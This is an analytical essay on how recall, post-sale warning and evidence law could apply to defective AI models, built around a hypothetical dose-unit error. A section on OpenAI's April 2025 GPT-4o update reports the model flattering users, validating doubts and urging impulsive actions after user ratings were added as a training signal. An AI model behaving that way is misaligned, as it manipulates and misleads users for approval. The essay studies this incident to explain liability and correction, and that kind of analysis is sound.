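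An earlier recall had a similar result. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to stop its cars from driving past stopped school buses, but a school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The completion rate is a reasonable measure of success when a mechanic replaces a bad switch with a good one, but for software it measures only whether the update arrived. Before closing a software recall, a regulator should also ask how often the failure occurs after the update.

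A company can limit what a product does until a fix works. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car drove into a flooded road, and the same day the company restricted driving where flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo decided on a recall four days later and reported it on 1 May, five working days after the decision, while it was still developing the permanent remedy. It lost some business because of the restrictions, but the danger did not have to continue while its engineers worked on the remedy.

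### What a lawsuit alone does not provide

A patient can sue over the dose error only after it has injured her, and winning compensates her without correcting the error for everyone else. The car recall system can act on a risk before anyone is hurt. It also gives one agency information from many companies and lets that agency require a repair for every affected car.

A duty to report partly answers the objection, made by both Ramakrishnan and Wagner, that liability penalises companies for knowing too much. Under a recall law, a company that finds a defect and stays silent commits a separate offence. The law is less effective against a company that never looks for defects, although early-warning rules help by requiring companies to report raw figures instead of conclusions.

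Whether the duty works depends on the size of the fine and the chance of discovery. Suppose a similar law covered AI models. By hiding the dose error for a year, the developer would avoid a $20 million repair and expect to pay $5 million in claims, a net gain of $15 million. A $35 million fine would outweigh that gain only if the chance of discovery were above about 43 percent. The threshold would fall to about 14 percent with a $105 million fine, and to less than 2 percent with the $900 million that GM forfeited.

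Claimants' lawyers can make it more likely that a defect is discovered, as they did with GM's ignition switch, so a recall system works better alongside lawsuits than without them. A recall also doesn't compensate people the defect has already injured. They get the same free repair as everyone else and have to sue for damages.

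## Medical device recalls

An app that recommends drug doses may legally be a medical device, so the device recall system could apply to the dose error more directly than the car recall system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs device recalls. It also reviews many devices before they go on sale, which NHTSA does not do for cars. That review can keep a dangerous device off the market, but it can also stop an injured patient from suing.

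### Reporting a recall

Manufacturers start almost all device recalls themselves. According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a company that begins correcting or removing a device to reduce a risk to health must report this within ten working days, even if user error caused the problem. The federal rule, *Reports of corrections and removals* in the eCFR, requires the company to list known injuries and everyone it supplied with the device. The company may state that its report is not an admission that the device hurt anyone. This slightly reduces the penalty Wagner describes for knowing about a defect, though claimants can usually obtain the report.

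A device manufacturer's deadline to report a defect starts when it begins a correction, not when it decides that the defect affects safety, as a carmaker's does. A manufacturer that knows of a defect and does nothing therefore never has to report it under this rule. Another rule covers some of these cases by requiring reports of malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, which could include a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time.

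The FDA sorts recalls into three classes:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.
- Class II: the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the device is unlikely to cause harm. The company has to keep a record but need not report the correction.

The dose error injures 25 people a year, all through the 50,000 questions that draw on records with the problem abbreviation. The injury rate among those questions is one in 2,000, though it sounds remote when averaged across all 50 million questions, at one in two million. The company would have to report a correction in either Class I or Class II. The class matters more if the company refuses to act, because the FDA can order it to stop distributing a device only if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The order also requires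 the company to tell health professionals to stop using the device, and the FDA can later extend it to a full recall. ProPublica's investigative series *With Every Breath* reports a watchdog's finding that the agency rarely forces recalls.

### Correcting a device without removing it

A removal means taking a device away from where it is used. A correction means repairing, adjusting, relabeling or inspecting the device where it is used, or monitoring patients. A software update is normally a correction, and it is a recall only if the device violates laws the FDA enforces. A company need not report an update that improves performance without reducing a risk to health.

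A developer might release a new version of a model that writes better code and no longer gets drug units wrong. If the integrator treated this as a routine improvement, clinics would not learn that some of the app's earlier answers were wrong. A nurse might have copied a wrong dose into a patient's chart, where colleagues would keep following it. A recall notice would give the clinic a reason to check its charts.

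Companies that receive a recall notice should pass it on to their own customers where necessary, which suits a supply chain that runs from developer to integrator to clinic. Depending on the recall, the recalling company may then have to contact all recipients, or a sample of them, to check that they received the notice and acted on it. As with Waymo's updates, this check does not show that the correction works.

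### When approval blocks a lawsuit

The FDA also sorts devices by risk, but here Class III is the most dangerous. New devices in this class need premarket approval unless they qualify for an easier route. Before approving a device, the FDA examines its design, labelling and studies and decides whether it is reasonably safe and effective. The easier route, called 510(k) clearance, requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32.

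In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery, and he needed emergency bypass surgery. His doctor had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above its rated limit of eight, and the label warned against using it in arteries like his. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law barred their claims because the catheter had premarket approval. States may not impose safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the court counted duties under state tort law as state requirements.

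The ruling has two limits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had let similar claims proceed over a device with 510(k) clearance, because that process assesses equivalence rather than safety. States may also award damages when a manufacturer breaks FDA rules, since such claims parallel federal law without adding to it.

Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that a jury sees the patient a design injured but not the patients it helped, whereas the FDA weighs the harm against the benefit. Viscusi's experiments on juries and risk analysis give this argument some support. The manufacturer of an approved device also needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety, so a jury could punish it for keeping a design it could not change on its own.

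Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, replied that Congress had passed the law to protect patients after a series of device failures. The best known was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive implant linked to 16 deaths by mid-1975. She found it hard to believe that Congress had silently left patients without compensation. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who said that even a thorough review can miss problems. Justice Stevens accepted the majority's reading of the text but said the court, not Congress, had supplied the argument about protecting innovation.

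Ginsburg's objection is strongest when the manufacturer discovers a defect after approval, because the FDA never weighed that defect. The agency can withdraw approval when it learns of new dangers, but it depends heavily on the manufacturer to report them.

*Riegel* would rarely protect a dosage app, since nearly all AI-enabled devices go through 510(k). If an app had full approval, the integrator could cite the ruling against a claim over the app's design. The developer could argue that it was also protected, because the statute restricts what states can require of a device, whichever company the patient sues. If that argument succeeded, the developer would expect to pay almost nothing for the error, however many patients the error injured. A patient might still try to show that a company had hidden malfunctions it was required to report, and that a report would have prevented her overdose.

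### Philips's breathing machines

Philips Respironics made ventilators and machines that help people with sleep apnoea breathe at night. It used polyurethane foam to muffle their noise. In heat and humidity the foam can break down, and users may then inhale particles and gases. The company announced a recall in June 2021, and FDA inspectors visited its Pennsylvania plant later that year. Their observations, in FDA (2021), show how long the company had known about the problem, though they are not a final finding by the agency.

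| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Philips emails its foam supplier about degradation, apparently after a customer raised it |
| November 2015 | Another Philips company begins preventive maintenance on ventilators in one market |
| August 2016 | The supplier confirms that the foam is likely to degrade |
| April 2018 | Philips tells the supplier that foam has entered ventilators' and patients' air pathways |
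| August 2018 | An internal email records a decision to keep the foam in one range of ventilators |
| December 2020 | A company assessment finds a significant biological risk to exposed patients |
| June 2021 | Philips announces the recall |

In 2018 Philips evaluated the danger in that range of ventilators, counted 17 cases and rated harm as unlikely. Its later analysis found 30 complaints about the same range from 2014 to 2017, and 1,254 confirmed foam complaints across all affected products by April 2021. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette counted more than 3,700 complaints over 11 years and said the company had withheld most of them from the FDA. MassDevice reported that Philips disputed how the articles characterised its conduct.

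The inspectors put the number of recalled machines at over 15 million, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania at over ten million in *In re* (2024), and Fortune (2024) at more than five million.

Philips replaced the foam with silicone. The inspectors noted that a different device with silicone foam had failed a test for gas emissions, so a new material needs its own safety check. Philips says in its account of the recall that it has dealt with more than 99 percent of "actionable" registrations for sleep machines, which excludes machines whose owners never registered. Work on the ventilators continued in May 2026, almost five years after the recall began.

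Philips agreed in May 2024 to pay $1.075 billion to people who said its sleep and respiratory machines had caused cancer or respiratory illness, without admitting liability. Another $25 million went into a fund for medical research and its costs, and a separate settlement covered buyers' financial losses. A court-approved agreement with the government also stops the company from selling new sleep and respiratory machines in the United States until it meets certain conditions.

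The settlements do not establish that the foam made anyone ill. Philips (2026) maintains that its tests showed the sleep machines are not expected to cause appreciable harm. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had considered the earlier tests inadequate and asked for more. Philips says the additional tests confirmed its findings. It also sued the laboratory that had tested the foam.

The injury settlement, published in a *Joint Notice of Filing* (2024), also released Philips's suppliers from participants' claims. It named two of them, Polymer Technologies and Polymer Molded Products, but did not decide whether any supplier was at fault. Philips could still seek contributions from makers of ozone-based cleaners for such machines.

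A foam supplier could argue in its defence that its material was sound for other uses and that Philips chose it for warm, damp air. It could also argue that it had told Philips about the risk by August 2016. The developer in the dose example has neither defence, because confusing milligrams with micrograms is wrong in any use and the developer has not told the integrators about the defect.

### How often manufacturers recall AI devices

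Two studies matched the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices with recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) used records from November 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed devices up to August 2024.

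| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recall events came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after authorisation |
| Link to clinical testing | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

The samples overlap heavily, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. The link between clinical testing and fewer recalls also weakened when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Testing may prevent some recalls, but companies that test may also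 be more careful in other ways.

Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues counted. A wrong dose is a similar failure. But Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled only 2.1 percent of software-only products, compared with 12.1 percent of those that combined software with hardware. Software-only products may be safer, or companies may correct them without calling the update a recall. Lee and colleagues left out such updates, so their figures cannot show which explanation is right.

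### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is slow for software that is retrained often. In 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what risks the changes might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

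An integrator's plan might let it adopt a new version of the foundation model once that version has answered 300,000 dosage questions without a unit error. This works if the integrator decides when to switch. If the developer changes a hosted model overnight, the app changes before anyone has run the test, and clinics end up using a version that neither the integrator nor the FDA has assessed.

The integrator needs a contract that requires the developer to keep the old version of the model available and to give notice of changes. Federal quality rules require device manufacturers to get a written promise of notice from suppliers where applicable. But those rules generally bind makers of finished devices, not makers of components, so a developer can refuse. A small integrator could then do little except choose another supplier.

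Testing could also be expensive. Each test costs $30,000, so 1,000 integrators would spend $30 million on every new version, more than the yearly cost of repairing the dose error. The developer could run the test once and share the results, though each integrator would still need to check that its own app worked with the new version. If the developer disclosed which abbreviation triggers the error, an integrator could check for that error with 300 questions for $30.

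Keeping the old version is also harmful if the new one corrects a known defect. If every integrator took three months to test and switch, the old model would produce another 125 wrong doses and injure about six people. A good plan would include a faster procedure for urgent safety corrections. The integrator would still have to report the correction, because a plan accepted in advance does not remove a risk to health.

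### What a foundation model lacks

The FDA decides whether a product is a medical device based on the use its manufacturer intends. A developer that sells a general-purpose model without a medical purpose will usually fall outside the device rules, and OpenAI's terms disclaim diagnosis and treatment. The duty to report and correct the dose error would then fall on the integrator, which is poorly placed to do either. Even the dosage app might escape regulation, because a 2016 statute exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its advice.

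Device manufacturers also have to know where their products went. A recall report identifies the affected devices and the customers who received them. The FDA also keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, which had 1,357 entries according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. No equivalent register links each foundation model to the products built on it. The developer of a hosted model knows its integrators but not the clinics that use their products, and a developer that has released its weights may know neither.

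Prior approval gives the FDA a description of how the device should be and a permission it can withdraw. American law does not require approval before a developer releases a foundation model, so a regulator that learned of the dose error would have neither. Lawmakers who required approval would have to decide whether it should also block patients' lawsuits. If it did, they could preserve some of the incentive to report defects by denying protection from lawsuits to any developer that concealed one.

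## Updating or withdrawing a model after release

Statutes require carmakers and device manufacturers to correct products already in use, and agencies enforce those statutes. Foundation models have no such agency in the United States, so a developer's duties after release depend mainly on the common law. Courts often require a company to warn people about a danger it discovers after the sale, but they rarely require a recall.

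### Warning people after the sale

Section 10 of the Restatement's volume on product liability makes a seller liable for harm if a reasonable seller would have given a warning after the sale. It can apply even if the product was not defective when sold. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012) sets out four conditions:

- The seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
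- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume they do not know of the risk.
- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

In 2006 Roderick Jenks fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack and was seriously injured. The only warning about riding there was one that Textron, the manufacturer, had put on the dashboard. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back. The company's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the request on. Textron also knew who owned the car, because the dealer that leased it to the racetrack used to ask for replacement decals.

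Textron argued that the racetrack's staff already knew about the danger. The judge answered that the test is what a reasonable seller would assume, not what the victim knew. He predicted that New Hampshire would adopt section 10, citing decisions under the law of more than ten other states, and allowed evidence on the claim at trial.

The developer of a hosted model would meet all four conditions once it knew of the dose error. It can identify its 1,000 integrators because it bills them, they are probably unaware of the error, and they can add a unit check. A specific notice would cost $100,000, and the harm is $50 million a year. If the developer has released the weights, it may not know whom to warn. A public notice could still prevent $500,000 of harm even if it reached integrators with only 1 percent of the traffic, but a court might decide that the second and third conditions were not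 met.

Some courts, including those of Illinois, reject the duty to warn after sale altogether, according to Bexis. Companies dislike the duty because it has no obvious end. Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, quotes the two law professors who drafted the Restatement's product liability volume as calling post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty".

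### Why courts seldom require a recall

Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically required the recall or the seller began one voluntarily. In both cases, the claimant must also show that the seller acted unreasonably in carrying out the recall. A survey by Bexis, who writes from the defence side, found that courts in many states had refused to impose broader liability.

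The Restatement gives two reasons against a general duty to recall products. First, companies regularly make their products safer, and they would face incalculable costs if every improvement obliged them to recall older versions. Second, government agencies are better able than juries to gather data on what a recall would involve. New York's highest court added another objection in *Adams v. Genie Industries* (2010). A separate duty to recall would have added nothing in that case, because the claimant gave the same reasons for recalling the lift truck as for not selling it in the first place.

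California law is less settled than the survey suggests. The decision that Bexis cites concerned a non-prescription medicine, and the court gave weight to the FDA's view that warnings were enough for the time being. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2003) is a standard jury instruction on negligent failure to recall or retrofit a product. Its notes cite *Lunghi v. Clark Equipment* (1984), in which an appeals court said a jury could find that a manufacturer's knowledge of injuries created a duty to conduct an adequate retrofit campaign. Retrofitting a product means altering it after it is in use, much like updating a hosted model.

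Both of the Restatement's reasons are weaker for a hosted model. The developer can change the model on its own servers without having to find and collect anything. Leaving recalls to an agency also makes less sense when no agency can order one.

Section 11 could discourage voluntary recalls. A developer that announces a correction and then carelessly leaves 300 integrators on the faulty version may be liable under this section, while one that never starts a recall is not. A developer that stays silent could still face claims for failure to warn and, if it knew of the danger, punitive damages.

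### A model supplied afresh with every question

Suppose a developer releases a hosted model in January and discovers the dose error in June. A nurse asks her question in September, and the wrong answer injures her patient. If the model were a car sold in January, the patient would need a post-sale duty to hold the company responsible for what it learned in June. But the developer's servers produced the answer in September, so the patient can argue, without relying on section 10 or section 11, that the developer supplied a defective product that day with full knowledge of the defect and no adequate warning.

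The developer would reply that it supplied the model once, when the integrator began using that version, and has only kept it running since. The contract might support this argument if the developer promised to keep the version unchanged. A court might also treat the continuing arrangement as a service, and the patient would then have to rely on negligence. The developer's decision to keep the model running after June would still be relevant.

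The date used to judge whether a safer design was feasible matters more when a remedy appears after release. Suppose nobody knows in January how to stop a model from endorsing delusions, and another company publishes an effective training method in June. A jury would find no safer alternative design if it considered what was feasible in January, but would find one if it considered September. American courts have not settled which date applies to a hosted model.

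Using the date of each answer would also require a developer that keeps eight older versions available to bring all eight up to current standards or withdraw them. The developer might then retire old versions quickly, which would disrupt the products built on them. Courts could reduce this problem by asking whether the old version was unreasonably dangerous, not just whether a newer one was better.

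### How European law treats updates

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective takes into account when the manufacturer placed it on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it afterwards, when that control ended. A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, itself or through another company. A hosted model therefore remains under the developer's control until the developer shuts it down.

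In Europe, a developer that can still update its model cannot escape liability for a missing safety update by proving that the defect arose after release. Suppose the company that runs clinics' drug records introduces a new abbreviation for micrograms two years after the model's release, and the model misreads it. The developer can still be liable because it could have updated the model.

The defence for undiscoverable defects also depends on scientific knowledge throughout the period of control, so a developer cannot rely only on what scientists knew at release.

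Released weights are harder to classify. The developer can publish corrected files, which looks like an ability to supply updates, even though it cannot make anyone install them. If it publishes no correction, a patient could argue that it failed to supply a necessary update. If it publishes one and an integrator ignores it, the integrator has failed to update its own app. The developer could then reasonably argue that it had done what was within its control, though the original files would still be defective.

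Reed Smith advises companies to document how long they support each product and why they stop, and to specify in their contracts who is responsible for safety updates. Such a contract can prevent the developer and the integrator from each assuming the other will act.

The European Commission can also intervene before anyone sues. *Article 93*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, allows it to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also ask the provider to take measures to reduce a systemic risk across the Union if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission's AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make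 them binding.

The power to withdraw a model is probably too drastic for the dose error. The Commission would have trouble justifying the loss of a model that answers 3 billion other questions a year when a filter could prevent the 500 wrong doses. It might use the power for a more general danger that the developer refused to correct. Even then, it could stop the developer from distributing the weights but could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

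### How to recall a model

To recall the model with the dose error, engineers would first try to reproduce the failure. They would need the exact model version, the integrator's instructions and the drug record, because any of these could affect the answer. They would also need to ask the question several hundred times, because the model usually gives the right dose even for the affected records.

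Once the engineers know the trigger, they can apply a temporary filter that blocks questions about records with the abbreviation. Suppose retraining the model will take 60 days. Without the filter, the error would injure about four people in that time and cause $8.2 million of harm. The filter would block answers worth about $164,000. The developer should therefore turn on the filter before retraining the model, even if some clinics complain about the refusals.

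Retraining the model on correctly labelled examples might remove the error itself. To check, the engineers could ask the new version 3,000 questions about the affected records. If it made no unit errors, they could be about 95 percent confident that the error rate had fallen below one in 1,000, a tenfold improvement. At ten cents a question, the test would cost $300.

Looking for new faults is harder, because retraining can change the model's behaviour in other areas. If the new version answered 300,000 random dosage questions without a mistake, the engineers could be confident only that its error rate was below about one in 100,000, which is the overall rate of the error they were trying to remove. A new version could pass this test and still contain a different fault almost as common as the old one. The developer therefore also needs targeted tests for the most dangerous mistakes and should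 keep monitoring answers after the change.

The developer then has to notify the integrators. A useful notice would identify the affected versions and the period in which they gave wrong doses, explain how to recognise a wrong answer, and give the release date of the corrected version. If the developer has kept logs, it can also send each integrator a list of the affected questions from its product, so that clinics know which patients' charts to check.

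Finally, the integrators move to the corrected version and the developer shuts down the old one. The developer should keep the filter on the old version until the shutdown, so that integrators have time to test the corrected version without exposing patients to the error.

### Why integrators stay on one version

Some model names always point to the developer's latest version, while others point to a fixed version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a June 2026 update to "chat-latest", which refers to the latest fast model in ChatGPT, and recommends using GPT-5.5 instead. An integrator that uses a name that points to the latest version receives corrections automatically, along with every other change. With a fixed version, it can test its product once and expect similar behaviour the next day.

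A model change can break a product without any obvious failure. Private DevOps (2026), a vendor's guide to changing models, warns that a new version may refuse different requests or format its answers differently without logging an error. The integrator may find out weeks later from a customer. Suppose a dosage app expects the number and the unit separately, but the corrected model writes "50 micrograms" as one piece of text. If the app keeps only the number and assumes milligrams, the correction causes the same overdose it was meant to prevent.

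OpenAI recommends testing the old and new models on representative requests and comparing the results before switching. It promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster change. It also emails customers who use the model. A developer that learned of the dose error could use a similar exception to act quickly, though a sudden shutdown could leave clinics without an app they rely on.

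Sometimes the company responsible for the final product does not know which model it contains. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that a plugin, an add-on made by another firm, may use GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's email about the shutdown would go to whoever holds the OpenAI account, who may be the plugin's maker. Cloud providers also have their own retirement schedules. According to a page on Microsoft's support site, some customers were to lose access to two versions of GPT-4o through its cloud on 31 March 2026. Requests to a retired model return errors, so a product that still depended on one of those versions would stop working.

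An integrator that has fine-tuned a model faces more work, because its fine-tuned version shuts down with the original. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. Existing active customers have until 6 January 2027 to start new fine-tuning jobs, eight days before the two remaining main versions of GPT-4o shut down. A small integrator that misses the 6 January deadline may have to change how its product works.

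### Why released weights stay in use

None of these shutdown methods works for released weights, because the developer has no access to the copies already in use. Other people may have fine-tuned those copies and passed them on under different names. The commentator Paul Roetzer said in remarks published by the Marketing AI Institute that OpenAI could not have rolled back GPT-4o if it had been an open model.

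Testing before release is more valuable when the developer cannot reverse the release. Suppose integrators responsible for half the traffic keep using the faulty weights for three years after the developer publishes a correction. Their apps would cause $75 million of harm in that time. A hosted model with a filter would cause almost none after the defect was discovered. A court applying negligence law could therefore reasonably expect more care before an irreversible release.

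### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

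The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests included none specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

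The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything or visit a dealer. OpenAI could act this quickly because it controlled the model and still had an earlier version that worked better. Restoring an earlier version would not fix the dose error if every version had it.

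OpenAI described the change as an update to ChatGPT, so integrators using older fixed versions of GPT-4o presumably never received it. The company admitted that it had not announced the update properly and that its release notes said too little. It promised to explain known limitations with future updates, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measured results were good.

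OpenAI took much longer to retire GPT-4o altogether. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had become attached to the model's agreeable style. When OpenAI (2026) announced the second withdrawal, it reported that by January 2026 only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

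Integrators kept access for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* covers the removal of one version from their service in February 2026, and Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) covers the shutdown of another.

| Date | Stage of GPT-4o's retirement |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT, then restores it for paying users |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT again |
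| 17 February 2026 | Integrators lose "chatgpt-4o-latest" |
| 23 October 2026 | Integrators lose the first version, from May 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 | Integrators are due to lose the two remaining main versions |

OpenAI announced the last of these dates only three months in advance, although under its current policy it promises six months' notice for generally available models. Some customers may be able to pay for continued access after a shutdown, so even a retired hosted model may remain in use.

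OpenAI attributed the model's removal from ChatGPT to low use and improvements in newer models, not to a safety defect. The episode still shows why an overly agreeable model can be hard to recall. Some users may value the behaviour that makes it dangerous for others, whereas car owners do not want to keep a faulty airbag. Customer demand would then push a developer to keep the model available.

### Whether a repair counts as evidence

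A developer might hesitate to correct a model if the correction would help injured people prove that it had been defective. In the United States, *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses this worry by preventing claimants from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first is that a repair is not necessarily an admission of fault, and here the committee quoted an English judge who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older" it must have been foolish before. The second is that courts should not discourage people from making things safer.

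The rule has exceptions. A claimant can use the repair to challenge a witness's truthfulness, or to prove that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this. The developer could keep out evidence of its new filter by conceding that the filter was already feasible before the injury. But that concession would give the patient an important part of her case for a safer alternative design.

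The rule also covers only measures taken after the claimant's injury. Suppose the developer releases a corrected model on 1 July but leaves some integrators on the old one. A patient injured in June cannot use the correction to prove a defect, but a patient injured by the old version in August can, because the correction came before the injury. The developer therefore has a legal reason to finish a recall promptly once it has a corrected version. It may also have a reason to delay releasing the correction until it can move all integrators at once, but that delay would be dangerous without a temporary filter.

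California allows more evidence of later repairs than most courts do. Darrell Ault was a passenger in a vehicle that fell into a canyon, and he blamed its aluminium gear box. Three years after the accident, the manufacturer switched to iron. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co*, Justice Mosk (1974) wrote for the state's Supreme Court that the jury could hear about the switch, because Ault was suing in strict liability and California's rule excludes later repairs only as proof of negligence or culpable conduct. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product unsafe and risk countless new lawsuits just to keep a repair from being used as evidence. Justice Clark, dissenting, noted that carmakers make hundreds of changes every year for many reasons, and feared that jurors would treat a single change as an admission. Most courts now exclude evidence of later repairs in product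 claims, and the federal rule has expressly done so since 1997.

Mosk's prediction may fail if few injuries lead to paid claims. Suppose wrong doses have caused $50 million of harm that has not yet gone to trial, and evidence of a new filter would raise the share of this harm that the developer pays for from 10 to 20 percent. Adding the filter would cost the developer $5 million in old claims and, if the developer bears the cost of refused answers, another $1 million a year. It would save $5 million a year in new claims, so the developer would come out ahead only after 15 months. OpenAI is due to withdraw the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its service for integrators after 16 months, so a developer that added a filter more than a month after release might expect to retire the faulty model before the filter had paid for itself. The risk of punitive damages would still be a reason to act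 sooner.

Written explanations receive less protection than repairs. Courts generally do not treat post-accident reviews as remedial measures, according to *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, a chapter of a legal treatise. A person harmed by the April 2025 version of GPT-4o might be unable to use the rollback to prove a defect, but could try to use OpenAI's published account of the testers' concerns. A cautious company might respond by publishing less about its mistakes, which would make it harder for other developers to avoid the same mistakes.

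Warnings can create a similar problem. Under *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser is admissible to prove the defect. A notice to integrators that the model confuses milligrams with micrograms could therefore help a patient in Texas prove her case. The developer should still send it, because if it leads integrators to check the units, it prevents new injuries and further claims. But the developer's lawyers may want to call the error a "known limitation" instead of a defect, and integrators may then not realise how urgently they need to act.

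## Whether liability makes firms fix defects: theory and other industries

A developer that finds the dose error can repair it, warn integrators, stop serving dosage apps or say nothing. Liability makes silence more expensive, but repair may not be the cheapest alternative. The table shows the yearly cost of each choice to a developer that has not found the trigger and so cannot use the cheap filter. Retraining removes the error for $20 million. A warning costs $100,000 and leads integrators that handle half the traffic to check the units. If the developer stops serving dosage apps, it loses the ten cents it earns per dosage question, or $5 million a year.

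| Choice | If a tenth of the harm leads to paid claims | If half does |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | $20 million | $20 million |
| Warn integrators | $2.6 million | $12.6 million |
| Stop serving dosage apps | $5 million | $5 million |
| Say nothing | $5 million | $25 million |

The developer does not retrain the model in either case. Under the heavier liability, it abandons the dosage apps, although clinics value the answers at $1 billion a year. If it found the trigger, the filter would cost about $1 million, less than any choice in the table. Economists have studied similar decisions about grills, drugs and medical implants.

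### When a recall pays

In 2000, two customers told the retailer Williams-Sonoma that they could not turn off the gas on a small grill. Nobody had been hurt, but the company offered nearly 1,000 buyers their $200 back plus a $50 gift certificate, and all but two grills came back. *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier 2011) contrasts this buyback with one for a gas heater linked to almost 40 deaths. The heater's maker offered $250 for heaters that had sold for $35, yet more than 7,000 of the 40,000 heaters probably stayed in use.

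Spier models a manufacturer that learns of a danger after the sale and is strictly liable for injuries. It gains by buying a product back for less than the claims it expects to pay. Some invented numbers show why it will buy back too few. Each product will cause $100 of expected harm, and owners value keeping theirs at anything from $0 to $200, in equal proportions. Half of them value it at less than the harm, so half should give it up. But the manufacturer will compensate anyone who is hurt, so owners return the product only if the price offered exceeds its value to them. At a price of *b* dollars, the manufacturer's gain per owner is

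(100 − *b*) × *b* / 200.

The manufacturer's gain is largest at $50, when only a quarter of owners accept. It then saves $12.50 per owner, and owners gain an average of $6.25. A campaign that cost $15 per owner would be worthwhile for the manufacturer and owners combined, but the manufacturer would not start it.

A duty to warn based on negligence does better in Spier's model. The manufacturer is liable only if it fails to give a warning that was worth its cost. Warned owners bear their own losses, so those who value the product at less than $100 stop using it. Spier concedes that the rule relies on "heroic assumptions", because a court would need to know the risk, the demand for the product and the cost of reaching customers. The result also holds only if the person warned is the person at risk. An integrator that ignores a warning about doses endangers somebody else's patients, so it will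 weigh the danger properly only if it expects to pay for their injuries.

Being able to correct a product later can also make its maker less careful at the start. In Spier's model, manufacturers invest most in safety before the sale when they have no liability, because buyers can see how safe the product is and will pay more for a safer one. Integrators can't see the dose error when they choose a model, so pressure from buyers would be weak.

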